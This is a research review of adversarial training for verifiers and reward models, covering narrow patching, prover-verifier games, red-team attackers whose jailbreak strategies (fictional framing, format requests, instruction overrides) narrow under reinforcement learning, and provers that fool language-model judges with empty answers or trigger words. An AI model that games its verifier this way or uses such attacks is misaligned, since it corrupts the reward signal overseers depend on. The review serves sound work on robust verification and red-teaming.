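# Diverse attackers and quality-diversity search in the training of robust verifiers

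## What is narrow patching, and why might varied attackers prevent it?

A verifier is a model trained to judge whether the work of another model, called the prover, is correct. It may accept or reject the work or give it a score, so reward models and language models that act as judges both count as verifiers. Developers use verifiers to grade benchmarks and to choose among several answers to one question, but mainly to provide reward in reinforcement learning. The prover writes many answers, the verifier scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

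Because this training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, researchers try to make verifiers hard to fool. They use an attacker, which is a model or search procedure that looks for wrong answers the verifier will accept, and then retrain the verifier on the answers it finds. This retraining often fixes only the weaknesses the attacker exploited. This problem is called narrow patching, and one proposed remedy is to use more varied attackers.

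A verifier can err by accepting bad work (a false positive) or rejecting good work (a false negative). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. Simple programs that compare a final answer with an answer key almost never accept a wrong answer in mathematics, but on average they reject 7 to 14% of right ones, mostly because of formatting and notation. Learned verifiers tend to err toward false positives instead. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one language model used as a verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. One exception, a reward model built for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

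Developers can trade false acceptances for false rejections. The verifier of advanced proofs in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. This makes the verifier less likely to accept a flawed proof, but it also gives a sound proof eight chances to be wrongly rejected. A verifier that rejects everything can't be fooled into accepting a flawed proof, so a claim of robustness means little without the false rejection rate.

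### Errors that a prover can learn to trigger

Reinforcement learning of this kind compares a prover's answers to the same question and reinforces those that receive more than the average reward. Suppose the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a right one with probability ρ⁻, and these errors are random rather than dependent on what the answer looks like. A right answer then receives an average reward of 1 − ρ⁻, and a wrong one ρ⁺. The gap between them, which is 1 with a perfect verifier, shrinks to J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. As long as J is above zero, training still pushes the prover in the right direction, but more weakly. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.02% on MATH-500 when experimenters flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed with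 30% flipped.

Other errors depend on something in the answer itself, such as a keyword, and a prover can learn to put it there. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in an otherwise perfect checker of decimal sums and trained two small language models against it. One version of the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", and another accepted any answer that contained "python". According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy stalled at 64.3% with "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% with "python", against 85.6% under the clean checker. The solutions that opened with "Certainly" were otherwise mostly sound, but nearly every answer now earned full reward, so the reward no longer distinguished good answers from bad. With "python", the models wrote imitation code followed by an invented result, and rewarding that behavior made them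 unlearn the arithmetic.

False rejections, even extreme ones, did less harm in the same experiments. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese and then learned the task with a delay. But if a verifier rejects everything in some domain, the prover gets no signal there and cannot improve.

The overall error rate predicts little of this. Egashira and colleagues also tested a checker that accepted near misses on either side of the right answer, then halved the accepted interval so that it covered only one side. The halved version made strictly fewer false acceptances at the start but gave worse results, probably because it taught the model to overshoot or undershoot consistently. A partial repair can therefore make a verifier a worse source of reward.

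Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, found a related result in a setting small enough to compute exactly: 64 single-digit multiplications, a tiny transformer, and a checker with one planted wrong answer per problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Each problem where the checker accepts that answer raises its probability across the whole model, and each problem where the checker rejects it lowers it. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. Afterward, the share was 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on a single problem and 16% when one wrong answer was accepted on all of them. The rise to 16% is within the noise of ten runs, but at a higher learning rate the increase was large and consistent. Two patches to the checker that removed equally many errors led to true accuracies that differed by up to 38 percentage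 points, so which errors a patch removes can matter more than how many it removes. These errors were planted in a rule, and a learned verifier may behave differently.

### The prover-verifier game

The obvious defense is to find the triggers before the prover does. In adversarial training, an attacker searches for failures of the current verifier. The experimenters add those failures to the training data with the correct labels and retrain the verifier, and then the attacker searches again. This process requires an independent way to know which answers are wrong, which is why much of the work uses mathematics problems with known answers.

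In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) model the loop as a game. A verifier answers a yes-or-no question about some input, and a single prover sends it a message that always argues for "yes". The prover is in effect helping the verifier when "yes" is true and attacking it when "yes" is false. They wanted two properties from the theory of interactive proofs. Completeness means that some prover can convince the verifier whenever the answer is yes. Soundness means that no prover can convince it when the answer is no. They proved that if the verifier commits to a strategy before the question is revealed and the prover responds, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols, but that if the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send nothing informative.

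Anil and colleagues ran toy experiments. In one, the verifier had to name the color of a plus sign hidden in a ten-by-ten grid, but it could look at only part of the grid and received coordinates from the prover. To test the trained verifier, they froze it, trained the prover further, and then optimized the messages directly against the verifier. This test has lasted better than the task. When the frozen verifier accepted an answer, it was right at least 99% of the time, while a verifier trained with a purely cooperative prover scored zero on the same measure. They cautioned that wrong proofs the verifier would accept may still exist and merely be hard to find, which applies to all later work as well.

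*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the game to language models and grade-school word problems. The provers and verifiers came from the GPT-4 family. They differed about a thousandfold in pretraining compute, according to OpenAI's plain-language summary, *prover verifier games improve legibility*.

A round starts with training the verifier. A base prover, with no game training yet, writes solutions to problems with known answers, and the experimenters keep equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. The verifier trains on pairs of solutions to the same problem and learns to score the correct one higher. Its weights then stay fixed while the prover trains by reinforcement learning on a separate set of problems. A prompt assigns the prover a helpful or sneaky role. The prover earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores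 highly, provided they are correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky role.

The reward rule that worked best gives a flat penalty of −1 to any solution that scores no better than the average of its batch. For a solution that scores above the average, the reward is its margin over that average, positive if the solution's correctness fits the prover's role and negative if it does not. A sneaky prover that writes a persuasive correct solution therefore loses reward.

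The next round changes only the verifier's training data. Both models start again from their original weights. The new verifier trains on a mixture of solutions from the base prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with the same number of solutions per problem as before. So the verifier can learn to reject an error if some sneaky prover used it, or if the base prover makes it by accident often enough. It has to generalize to catch errors outside that mixture.

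To test whether the verifiers had become robust, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against the verifier from each of five rounds, using three reward rules. These attackers generally needed more training steps to succeed against later verifiers. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attacker succeeded within 8,000 steps after round 0, but two of the three could still beat verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute until round 4. These results are evidence of robustness beyond the training attacks, but Kirchner and colleagues call their tests "far from complete", and the three attackers shared a model family and differed mainly in their reward rules.

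Two side experiments in the same paper show possible signs of narrow patching. In the first, the prover had no assigned role and was rewarded only with the verifier's score. Verifiers trained this way became harder for that kind of prover to fool, but only sometimes became more robust against the other two kinds. The second experiment used a reward rule that put correctness or incorrectness ahead of persuasion. It gave no steady gain, and between rounds 1 and 3 the sneaky prover succeeded sooner. The authors suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers had developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style and learned little about mathematics.

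Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, rebuilt the game with open models, using Llama-2-7b-chat as the prover and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 as the verifier. They studied a side effect of the 2024 game, whose provers wrote clearer solutions but got fewer of them right. They split the prover into a solver, which is trained only for correctness and then frozen, and a translator, which rewrites the solver's solution for the verifier. The translator must either keep the solver's answer (the faithful role) or argue for a wrong one (the sneaky role), in which case it is given the true answer so that it can avoid it. Over eight rounds the translator kept almost all of the solver's accuracy (56.9% against 57.0%), while their reproduction of the ordinary game, with one prover doing both jobs, ended at 22.3%. In the decoupled game, the sneaky translator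 needed more steps to succeed in round 2 than in round 1.

Kim and Lee stopped the reproduction of the ordinary game early, in round 4, after its sneaky prover had trained for eight epochs without ever matching the helpful prover's verifier score.

### When the attacker stops succeeding

A sneaky prover may stop fooling the verifier because the verifier now catches every wrong solution the prover can produce. It may also stop because it keeps producing variations on errors the verifier has already learned to catch, and never tries other kinds. The training curve looks the same in both cases. Round 4 of the reproduction fits either explanation, since the run used one attacker with one training budget.

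One valid attack that changes a model's output proves a vulnerability, but a failed attack has to be reported together with the search that produced it, as *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) argues for paraphrase attacks on text models. The size of the search alone can change the conclusion. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), adversarial training appears to improve a document retriever much more when the attacker runs a small search than when it runs one with twice the width and four times the steps.

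Running the same attacker for more steps only partly answers the question, because it may keep searching in the same place. Testing with an attacker that searches differently would show which of the two readings is right.

### One error repaired, another left open

A word problem from Kim and Lee illustrates the terms. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today. How many did it lend in total? The correct answer is 168, but by round 8 their sneaky translator had learned to calculate today's 126 books correctly and then give 126 as the final answer, leaving out the last addition.

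That wrong solution is an attack, a single output written to be accepted. Stopping one step short is an exploit if it works on problem after problem. The exploit relies on a weakness, a fault in the verifier, which here would be a failure to check that the final number answers the question. Many attacks with quite different wording could use the same weakness.

Suppose the verifier has a second weakness. It checks the arithmetic but not whether the equations match the words. A solution based on misreading "three times as many" as "three more" gets 45 books for today and 87 in total, with no arithmetic errors. The sneaky prover has succeeded by stopping short and has never tried a misreading. The verifier retrains on many solutions that stop short, and the attack success rate, the share of attacks that it accepts, falls to almost zero, but it would still accept the answer of 87. This is an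 example of narrow patching, which is adversarial training that repairs the exploits seen in training and leaves other weaknesses open.

The patch can also be too broad. A verifier might learn to distrust any solution that ends with a multiplication. That would keep the attack success rate low, but the verifier would also wrongly reject 126 when the question asks only about today.

The best-documented real example in Gupta and Joshi's review is a language-model judge. Its developers searched for short strings that made the judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned it to resist them. In later reinforcement learning against the judge, the mean number of false acceptances fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight earlier collapses recurred. But another search found new strings that made the hardened judges accept between 8.75% and 31% of wrong answers. Searches against unhardened judges had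 mostly reached rates above 90%, so the fine-tuning gave partial protection against strings not used in it.

Checkers that are not trained models show the same pattern. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a language model write rubrics, which are weighted checklists for grading medical answers, and have an adversary write useless answers that satisfy them. After each repair the adversary tries again, and they count any win against the new rubric as a new loophole. They stop after two repairs and train on the task even if the adversary still wins. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a task where the code that checks a computer-using agent's work is open to three independent attacks, through fake packages, fake processes and fake binaries, so blocking one leaves the other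 two.

Repeated search can produce broader patches. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to attack a benchmark's checking code, another to patch it and a third to confirm that the patched code still accepts honest work. The cycle then repeats, with each patch exposing the next exploit. On KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors, the loop cut the attack success rate from 62% to 0% on publicly reported exploits held out from the process. Narrow patching is thus common in adversarial training but not inevitable, at least where a repair means rewriting explicit code. Retraining a neural network gives much less control over what the repair covers.

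### The hypothesis and its three assumptions

The hypothesis under test is that a verifier will have fewer weaknesses after training if the attacker covers more of them. The attacker might be a single model rewarded for novelty, a search that keeps an archive of different attacks, a population of models, or a procedure that generates errors without a trained attacker. Attacks can also vary in form. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a generator corrupts single correct steps of a solution, and a verifier that judges reasoning step by step learns to catch them. Every version of the argument rests on three assumptions, each of which could fail independently.

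The argument for varied attackers assumes that ordinary attackers are narrow, meaning that they settle on a few exploits. The sneaky prover's reward gives some reason to expect this, since it rewards fooling the verifier but gives no bonus for doing so in a new way. Whether trained attackers actually behave this way has to be measured. If one well-trained attacker already finds most of the exploits within reach, extra variety will add little.

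It also assumes that experimenters can produce the useful kind of variety. A prover can word the missing addition in many ways and still attack only one weakness. Variety in wording (surface diversity) therefore doesn't guarantee variety in the faults that the attacks exploit (weakness diversity), and experimenters need a separate test to tell the two apart.

The remaining assumption is that varied attacks lead to varied repairs. A small verifier may lack the capacity to learn every distinction it sees. In the 2024 game, training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, though Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause. Their mixture also held a fixed number of solutions per problem, so each added kind of attack leaves fewer examples of the others. Some weaknesses also matter more than others. If the result of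 Li and colleagues carries over to learned verifiers, an attacker could cover twice as many weaknesses and still miss the one that a prover in training would find and use everywhere.

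## Do attackers trained by reinforcement learning settle on a few exploits?

Attackers trained by reinforcement learning tend to settle on a few kinds of attack as training goes on, which researchers call diversity collapse. Most of the evidence for this comes from red teaming, in which one language model writes prompts meant to draw harmful replies from a chat model. There is less evidence from work on verifiers, and it comes mainly from training runs that went wrong.

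The tendency to settle on a few exploits appeared in early work on training attackers by reinforcement learning. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used DeepMind's Gopher model to write questions for a chatbot built on the same 280-billion-parameter model, and a classifier to flag offensive replies. Before reinforcement learning, half a million of the attacker's questions drew an offensive reply 3.7% of the time. The researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point to keep it from collapsing onto a single successful question. With the weakest penalty they tried, the attacker succeeded over 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". With a stronger penalty, its questions were about as varied and effective as those of paid human adversaries.

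### Training an attacker and a defender together

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, found the same narrowing in AdvGRPO, a system that trains both an attacker and a defender. The defender is the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model, and the attacker is a Qwen2.5 model with 7 or 14 billion parameters. Both learn by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which reinforces outputs that score above the average for their prompt.

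The attacker first trains alone against a fixed target. Without this head start the defender dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. The two models then take turns of ten steps each. During the attacker's turn, it writes eight attacks for each harmful request and the defender answers them. GPT-4.1 rates each answer from 0 to 10 on how well it addresses the request (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d). The attack reward is

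A = a(c + d) / 200,

so a refusal or an off-topic answer earns the attacker almost nothing. An additional reward, with half the weight, scores the attack itself for keeping to the request, following the assigned strategy and reading coherently. Neither reward favors a new kind of attack over an old one.

During the defender's turn, half of the requests are harmful and half are benign. The defender earns 1 − A on the harmful ones and a helpfulness score on the benign ones, so it can't do well by refusing everything.

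The table shows the attack success rate on four benchmarks before and after co-training. The last column shows results for AdvGame, an earlier method that trains a separate attacker and defender on pairs of better and worse outputs.

| Benchmark | Untrained defender | AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
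| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% | 8.5% |
| Do-Anything-Now | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% | 10.3% |

With the larger attacker, the success rate fell by at least three-quarters on the first three benchmarks but by only 39% on Do-Anything-Now, a set of jailbreaks collected from the wild. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's narrow output may be the reason. Their experiments don't test this plausible explanation. AdvGame did better on these jailbreaks, but it also uses a different training algorithm, and they did not measure how varied its attacks were.

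The main results come from one run per setting. Three shorter runs with the larger attacker gave a similar average on Do-Anything-Now, 22.9%. The defender trained against the larger attacker also wrongly refused more requests, complying with 88.8% of benign WildJailbreak prompts that resemble harmful ones, down from 99.2% before training.

### Two remedies that changed the wording

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to keep the attacker varied by keeping its word choice unpredictable. They trained three 14-billion-parameter attackers for 200 steps against a fixed GPT-4.1, one in the ordinary way and two with a remedy meant to preserve variety. Each then wrote eight attacks for every test request. In the samples the researchers read, the ordinary attacker almost always presented the request as material for a thriller or crime novel.

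One remedy was to give the attacker a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its next token is. The bonus applied only to the first five tokens of an attack, where the attacker settles on a strategy. It lowered the overlap in phrasing between attacks, measured by Self-BLEU, from 0.42 to 0.30, but it also cut the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. The new attacks mentioned documentaries, screenplays, training courses and consultancies, but they still placed the harmful request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario, so Bullwinkel and colleagues consider the added variety superficial. A bonus 50% larger made the attacker incoherent.

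The other remedy, on-policy entropy-flow optimization, rescales each token's contribution to the update so that total entropy stays constant. It left the success rate at 83.8%, and the attacker kept writing thrillers. Entropy was already nearly in balance, so the method had little to correct.

Because this comparison included no untrained attacker, it shows that the trained attackers used a narrow range of exploits, but not how much variety the training had removed.

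### How much variety training removes

Tava (2026) provides the missing baseline in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. Tava reproduced the co-training with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 attacker and a different chat model, Phi-4-mini, as the defender. In each attacker update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and was rewarded only for attacks that a classifier judged successful. After every two attacker updates, the defender trained once on successful attacks, learning to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answer. Each of the three runs had 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates.

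To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests after every update. An embedding model turns each attack into a vector, so that texts with similar content lie close together. For a request b, let d(b, u) be the average cosine distance between all pairs of its valid attacks after update u, with u = 0 for the untrained attacker. Attack diversity retention is

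ADR(u) = Σ d(b, u) / Σ d(b, 0),

where both sums run over the requests. A value of 1 means that the attacker has kept its original spread. Before training, Tava set 0.75 as the line for a real reduction and required the whole 95% confidence interval to lie below it while attacks kept succeeding.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 8 attacker updates | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ADR after 16 updates | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
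| ADR after 24 updates | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| First-attempt success, untrained | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-attempt success after 24 updates | 85% | 58% | 77% |

All three runs met the criterion at the end, but none met it at the two earlier checks. Diversity rose at first in two of the runs, reaching 1.41 after one update in Run 1 and 1.66 after two updates in Run 2. Someone who stopped those runs at these points would have concluded that reinforcement learning makes attackers more varied.

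Attack success kept growing while diversity fell. The success rates in the table are against the original, untrained defender, but the attacker also improved against the defender it was training with, as its median success rate in training rose from 4% over the first three updates to 40% over the last three. Each defender update took only about a dozen optimizer steps, so these runs can't show what happens when the defender keeps up. Tava also did not run the planned held-out tests. The study therefore confirms that the attacks narrowed but provides no evidence on whether this narrowing left the defender open to other attacks.

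The size of the loss is less certain than the close agreement of the final values suggests. Tava decided to stop after seeing all three runs below the line, so the confidence intervals are narrower than they should be. The attacks also grew longer, to about twice their original length in two runs, and longer attacks tend to lie closer together even before training. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the final values rose to between 0.68 and 0.72, and the confidence intervals reached above 0.75 but stayed below 1.

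*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), a follow-up by the same author, adds one more co-trained run, which ended at 0.55. An attacker trained against a fixed defender ended at 0.52, so the narrowing doesn't depend on co-training. All of these attackers have 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and much larger ones may behave differently.

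### A narrower attacker can still find more exploits

Attack diversity retention counts every valid attack, whether or not it works. The untrained attackers produced more varied attacks, but hardly any succeeded. A defender needs examples of attacks that work, so the trained attackers are more useful.

Tava sorted the successful attacks into seven families by their similarity to short descriptions. Hypothetical framing, which presents the request as fiction or a thought experiment, rose from 14.4% of successes in the first three updates to 63.2% in the last three. But the total number of successes also rose, from 541 to 5,616, out of the same number of attempts. Multiplying the shares by these totals shows that successes asking for the content in another format, such as a translation or a list, rose from about 290 to 880, and successful attempts to override the defender's instructions rose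 from about 90 to 430. Only false claims of authority produced fewer successes late in training than early.

By this count, the attackers kept the other kinds of attack but mostly used one that worked better. Someone who saved every successful attack could still build a varied training set by drawing equally from each family. But in these experiments the defender trained on at most 64 successful attacks per round, and their mix of families followed the attacker's own. In the follow-up's co-trained run, hypothetical framing grew from 16% to 56% of that training data within six rounds.

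The family labels are rough, because the embedding model that measures spread also assigns them and no person checked them. In Run 3, the final successes were spread fairly evenly over four families, yet diversity retention fell as far as in Run 1, where one family made up 79% of the final successes. The follow-up found a similar mismatch in one of the three original runs, where the mix of families became more even while attacks within the same family moved closer together.

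Tava used a different measure of text, comparing the three-word sequences in attacks on the same request, and found no comparable decline in any run of the follow-up. Yet by the end of the co-trained run, more than 80% of the training attacks began with the same four words. An opening that short contains only two three-word sequences, so it barely affects the measure. The attacker was still varying its wording while repeating the same approach.

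None of these numbers is a count of the defender's weaknesses. Spread in an embedding space is at best a proxy for how varied those weaknesses are, and these studies don't test how good a proxy it is.

### Provers that fooled a judge with empty answers

With verifiers, the clearest cases involve no designated attacker, only an ordinary prover trained on the verifier's score.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the prover settled almost entirely on one exploit. The prover was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the judge was the 72-billion-parameter version. The judge received the question, the prover's response and the correct answer, and had only to decide whether the response matched the answer. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of the trained prover's responses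 were the same short heading, which introduced reasoning that never followed. Nearly all the rest were similar opening phrases. The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct.

This is a more extreme collapse than any in the chat-model studies, where attackers varied the story around the request. A single phrase worked on almost every question, so using a different one would not have increased the prover's reward. The run also exposed only one weakness in the judge, which may have others that this prover never found.

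Other runs ended similarly. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a prover trained against a small fine-tuned verifier until training collapsed, and most of its exploits were single symbols or long stretches of gibberish. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) repeated each experiment in *AdvJudge-Zero* ten times, which gives a better idea of how often this happens. Against an unhardened 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, five of ten runs collapsed on MATH and three of ten on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Gupta and Joshi report that the MATH runs that collapsed mostly converged on empty outputs, within about 170 steps. The other five MATH runs did not collapse, so even a serious weakness may go unexploited in a single run.

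A sneaky prover in the prover-verifier game could also earn reward with an empty answer. But retraining the verifier after each round would soon remove such an easy exploit, and these runs don't show how varied the sneaky prover's next attempts would be.

### What the repair covered

Zhao and colleagues trained new judges rather than retraining the one that had failed. They started with 160,000 existing examples of answers labeled right or wrong. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution, kept only its first sentence, and labeled that sentence as a wrong answer. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on all 180,000 examples.

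They tested the judges on ten near-empty responses that were not in the training data. Averaged over five sets of questions, the original 72-billion-parameter judge accepted them 66.8% of the time, and the repaired 7-billion-parameter judge 0.1%. An earlier judge, fine-tuned from the same 7-billion-parameter model on the 160,000 examples alone, already accepted them 1.1% of the time, so most of the difference did not come from the 20,000 added examples. Those examples helped most in the worst case, where they cut the acceptance rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

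The repair also worked on attacks unlike the added examples. Those examples were all full sentences, but the repaired judge also rejected single punctuation marks and one-word headings in several languages. It did not seem to become too strict. Its agreement with human graders was 0.90, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.91 for the earlier judge, though Zhao and colleagues don't report a separate false rejection rate.

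Li, Wu and Liu searched more widely by collecting hundreds of short strings that had fooled other models and trying them on the repaired judge. At least one string fooled the judge on 2.3% to 9.6% of questions, depending on the question set, compared with at most 0.02% for the original ten responses. Part of that increase comes from making more attempts per question. The strings worked only when they replaced the whole answer. When Li, Wu and Liu added them to the end of complete but wrong solutions, the repaired judge accepted none of those solutions.

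Those strings came from searches against other models, so a search against the repaired judge might find more. Zhao and colleagues did not train a new prover against it. They also repaired the judge only against phrases that open a solution, and left phrases near the end, such as a claim to have checked the answer, for later work.

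## What in the training loop makes attackers narrow?

Rewarding an attacker only for success does not encourage it to vary its attacks, and training can turn a small difference in success rate into a large difference in how often each kind of attack appears. The usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the base model, is often too weak to prevent this. The mathematics behind this narrowing is simple but describes idealized attackers. Tava made the most detailed attempt to trace the narrowing in a real attacker. The results fit the mathematics but do not prove that the mechanism it describes is the cause.

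### What a success-only reward reinforces

Suppose an attack earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. An attacker that repeats one reliable attack then earns as much as an attacker with a hundred different reliable attacks. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that infinitely many policies tie for the highest reward, and nothing in the reward favors the varied ones. If one attack works slightly better than all the others, the tie disappears and the best policy is to use only that attack. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes this collapse in language models trained on reward alone.

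Group relative policy optimization, the algorithm behind most of the attackers in the previous section, gives each attack an advantage based on how its reward r compares with the rewards of the other attacks on the same request:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

Suppose the attacker writes 16 attacks and 4 succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update makes the tokens of successful attacks more likely and the tokens of failed attacks less likely.

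The four successes get +1.73 each, whether they are four different exploits or one exploit in four wordings. If three of them present the request as fiction and one presents it as a translation exercise, the fiction approach gets three times as much total reinforcement as the translation approach.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, writes the advantage as √((1 − p)/p) for a success and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a failure, where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A single success among 16 attacks gets +3.87, but when 15 succeed, each success gets only +0.26. This extra weight for rare successes depends only on how hard the request was, not on whether the attack is new. The lone success gets +3.87 even if the attacker has used the same story a thousand times on other requests. When all 16 attacks succeed, every advantage is zero, so the group does nothing to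 restore variety.

### How a small edge compounds

If an attacker uses two families of attack equally often, and family A succeeds 30% of the time and family B 20%, the average success rate is 25%. The average advantage is then about +0.12 for A and −0.12 for B. Training discourages B on balance, even though it sometimes fools the target, because its failures outweigh its successes. The next batch therefore contains more of A.

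If the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of exp(0.1), or about 10.5%, with each update, it reaches exp(2.4), or about 11 to 1, after 24 updates. A then makes up 92% of the attacks. This calculation is idealized because the growth factor is an assumption and the success rates never change.

As A takes over, the average success rate approaches A's own. When A outnumbers B 11 to 1, the average is 29.2%, so A's advantage has shrunk to about +0.02 and B's has fallen to −0.20. By then, training narrows the attacker mainly by suppressing B.

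In practice the growth would not be constant. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the rate for a simple learner that chooses among fixed outcomes and follows the gradient of its average reward. The logarithm of the ratio changes at the rate

p(A)·a(A) − p(B)·a(B),

where p is an outcome's current share and a is its reward minus the average. In the example, the rate at 11 to 1 is less than a third of the rate at the start. The lead grows more slowly, but nothing reverses it.

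The same formula shows that a family can increase its lead just by being more common. Suppose two families succeed equally often and the attacker's remaining attempts all fail. Both families have the same positive a, but the more common one has the larger p, so its lead grows. An attacker can therefore end up with the exploit it used most at the start, even if another works just as well.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable whenever training maximizes average reward. But their learner adjusts each outcome separately, while in a language model an update to one attack also changes the probability of others. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, measured this effect in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solving mathematics problems. Reinforcing one solution tended to reinforce others that used the same method, but had a weak or negative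 effect on those that used different methods. If attacks behave the same way, it is a reasonable simplification to treat a family as a unit that grows or shrinks together.

### The penalty for leaving the base model

Most attackers also train with a penalty that should limit this drift. The training objective becomes the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the attacker's own outputs. Here π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the attacker and the base model, respectively, write y.

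*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible policy in a few lines. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

R(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0,

where R(y) is the reward and λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β).

So the ratio between the probabilities of two options is their ratio in the base model multiplied by exp(reward difference / β). The table applies this to families A and B, assuming that the base model uses them equally often and that each family's reward is its success rate.

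| β | Ratio of A to B at the optimum | Share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.02 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 0.005 | 485 million to 1 | almost 100% |

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that setting, a reward difference of 0.1 produces a probability ratio of about 10⁴³ to 1.

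These figures are also idealized, because they describe the end point of perfect training, which two dozen updates may not approach. Tava used β = 0.005 and Bullwinkel and colleagues used 0.1 for their attacker, but neither value can be used directly in the formula, because both studies rescale the rewards within each group.

The calculation also treats each family as a single option. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that options with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the base model, however small β is. Suppose each individual attack either always works or never does. All the working attacks then have a reward of 1, and as β shrinks, the best policy approaches the base model with the failing attacks removed. Since 30% of A's attacks and 20% of B's would work, the ratio of A to B would approach 3 to 2.

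The attacker would have to learn exactly which attacks work within each family to reach that gentler result. Dymetman argues that language models often can't represent a distribution that precise, and that a small β then drives them toward a few successful outputs that are easy to produce reliably. He demonstrates this with sequences of three symbols, each chosen from the same three options. A checker accepts a sequence if its first and last symbols match, but the model sees only the second symbol when it chooses the third. At β = 0.5, the model spread its output over about 19 of the 27 sequences. At β = 0.2, three sequences that repeat a single symbol had 97% of the probability, and at β = 0.1 just one of them did. The checker accepts nine sequences, so the model had nearly stopped producing the other eight, which would also have earned full reward. Even a model that could represent the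 ideal distribution collapsed when β was small enough, because of the path that training took.

Attackers become narrow partly because of the form of the penalty. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that the penalty punishes a model for writing things the base model would rarely write, but not for dropping things the base model would often write. If 5% of the base model's attacks present the request as fiction, an attacker that writes only those, in their original proportions, has a divergence of log 20, or about 3. With β = 0.005, the penalty is 0.015 in reward, and a success rate only 1.5 percentage points higher would offset it. With β = 0.1, the penalty would be 0.3, which would outweigh a 10-point gain in success rate.

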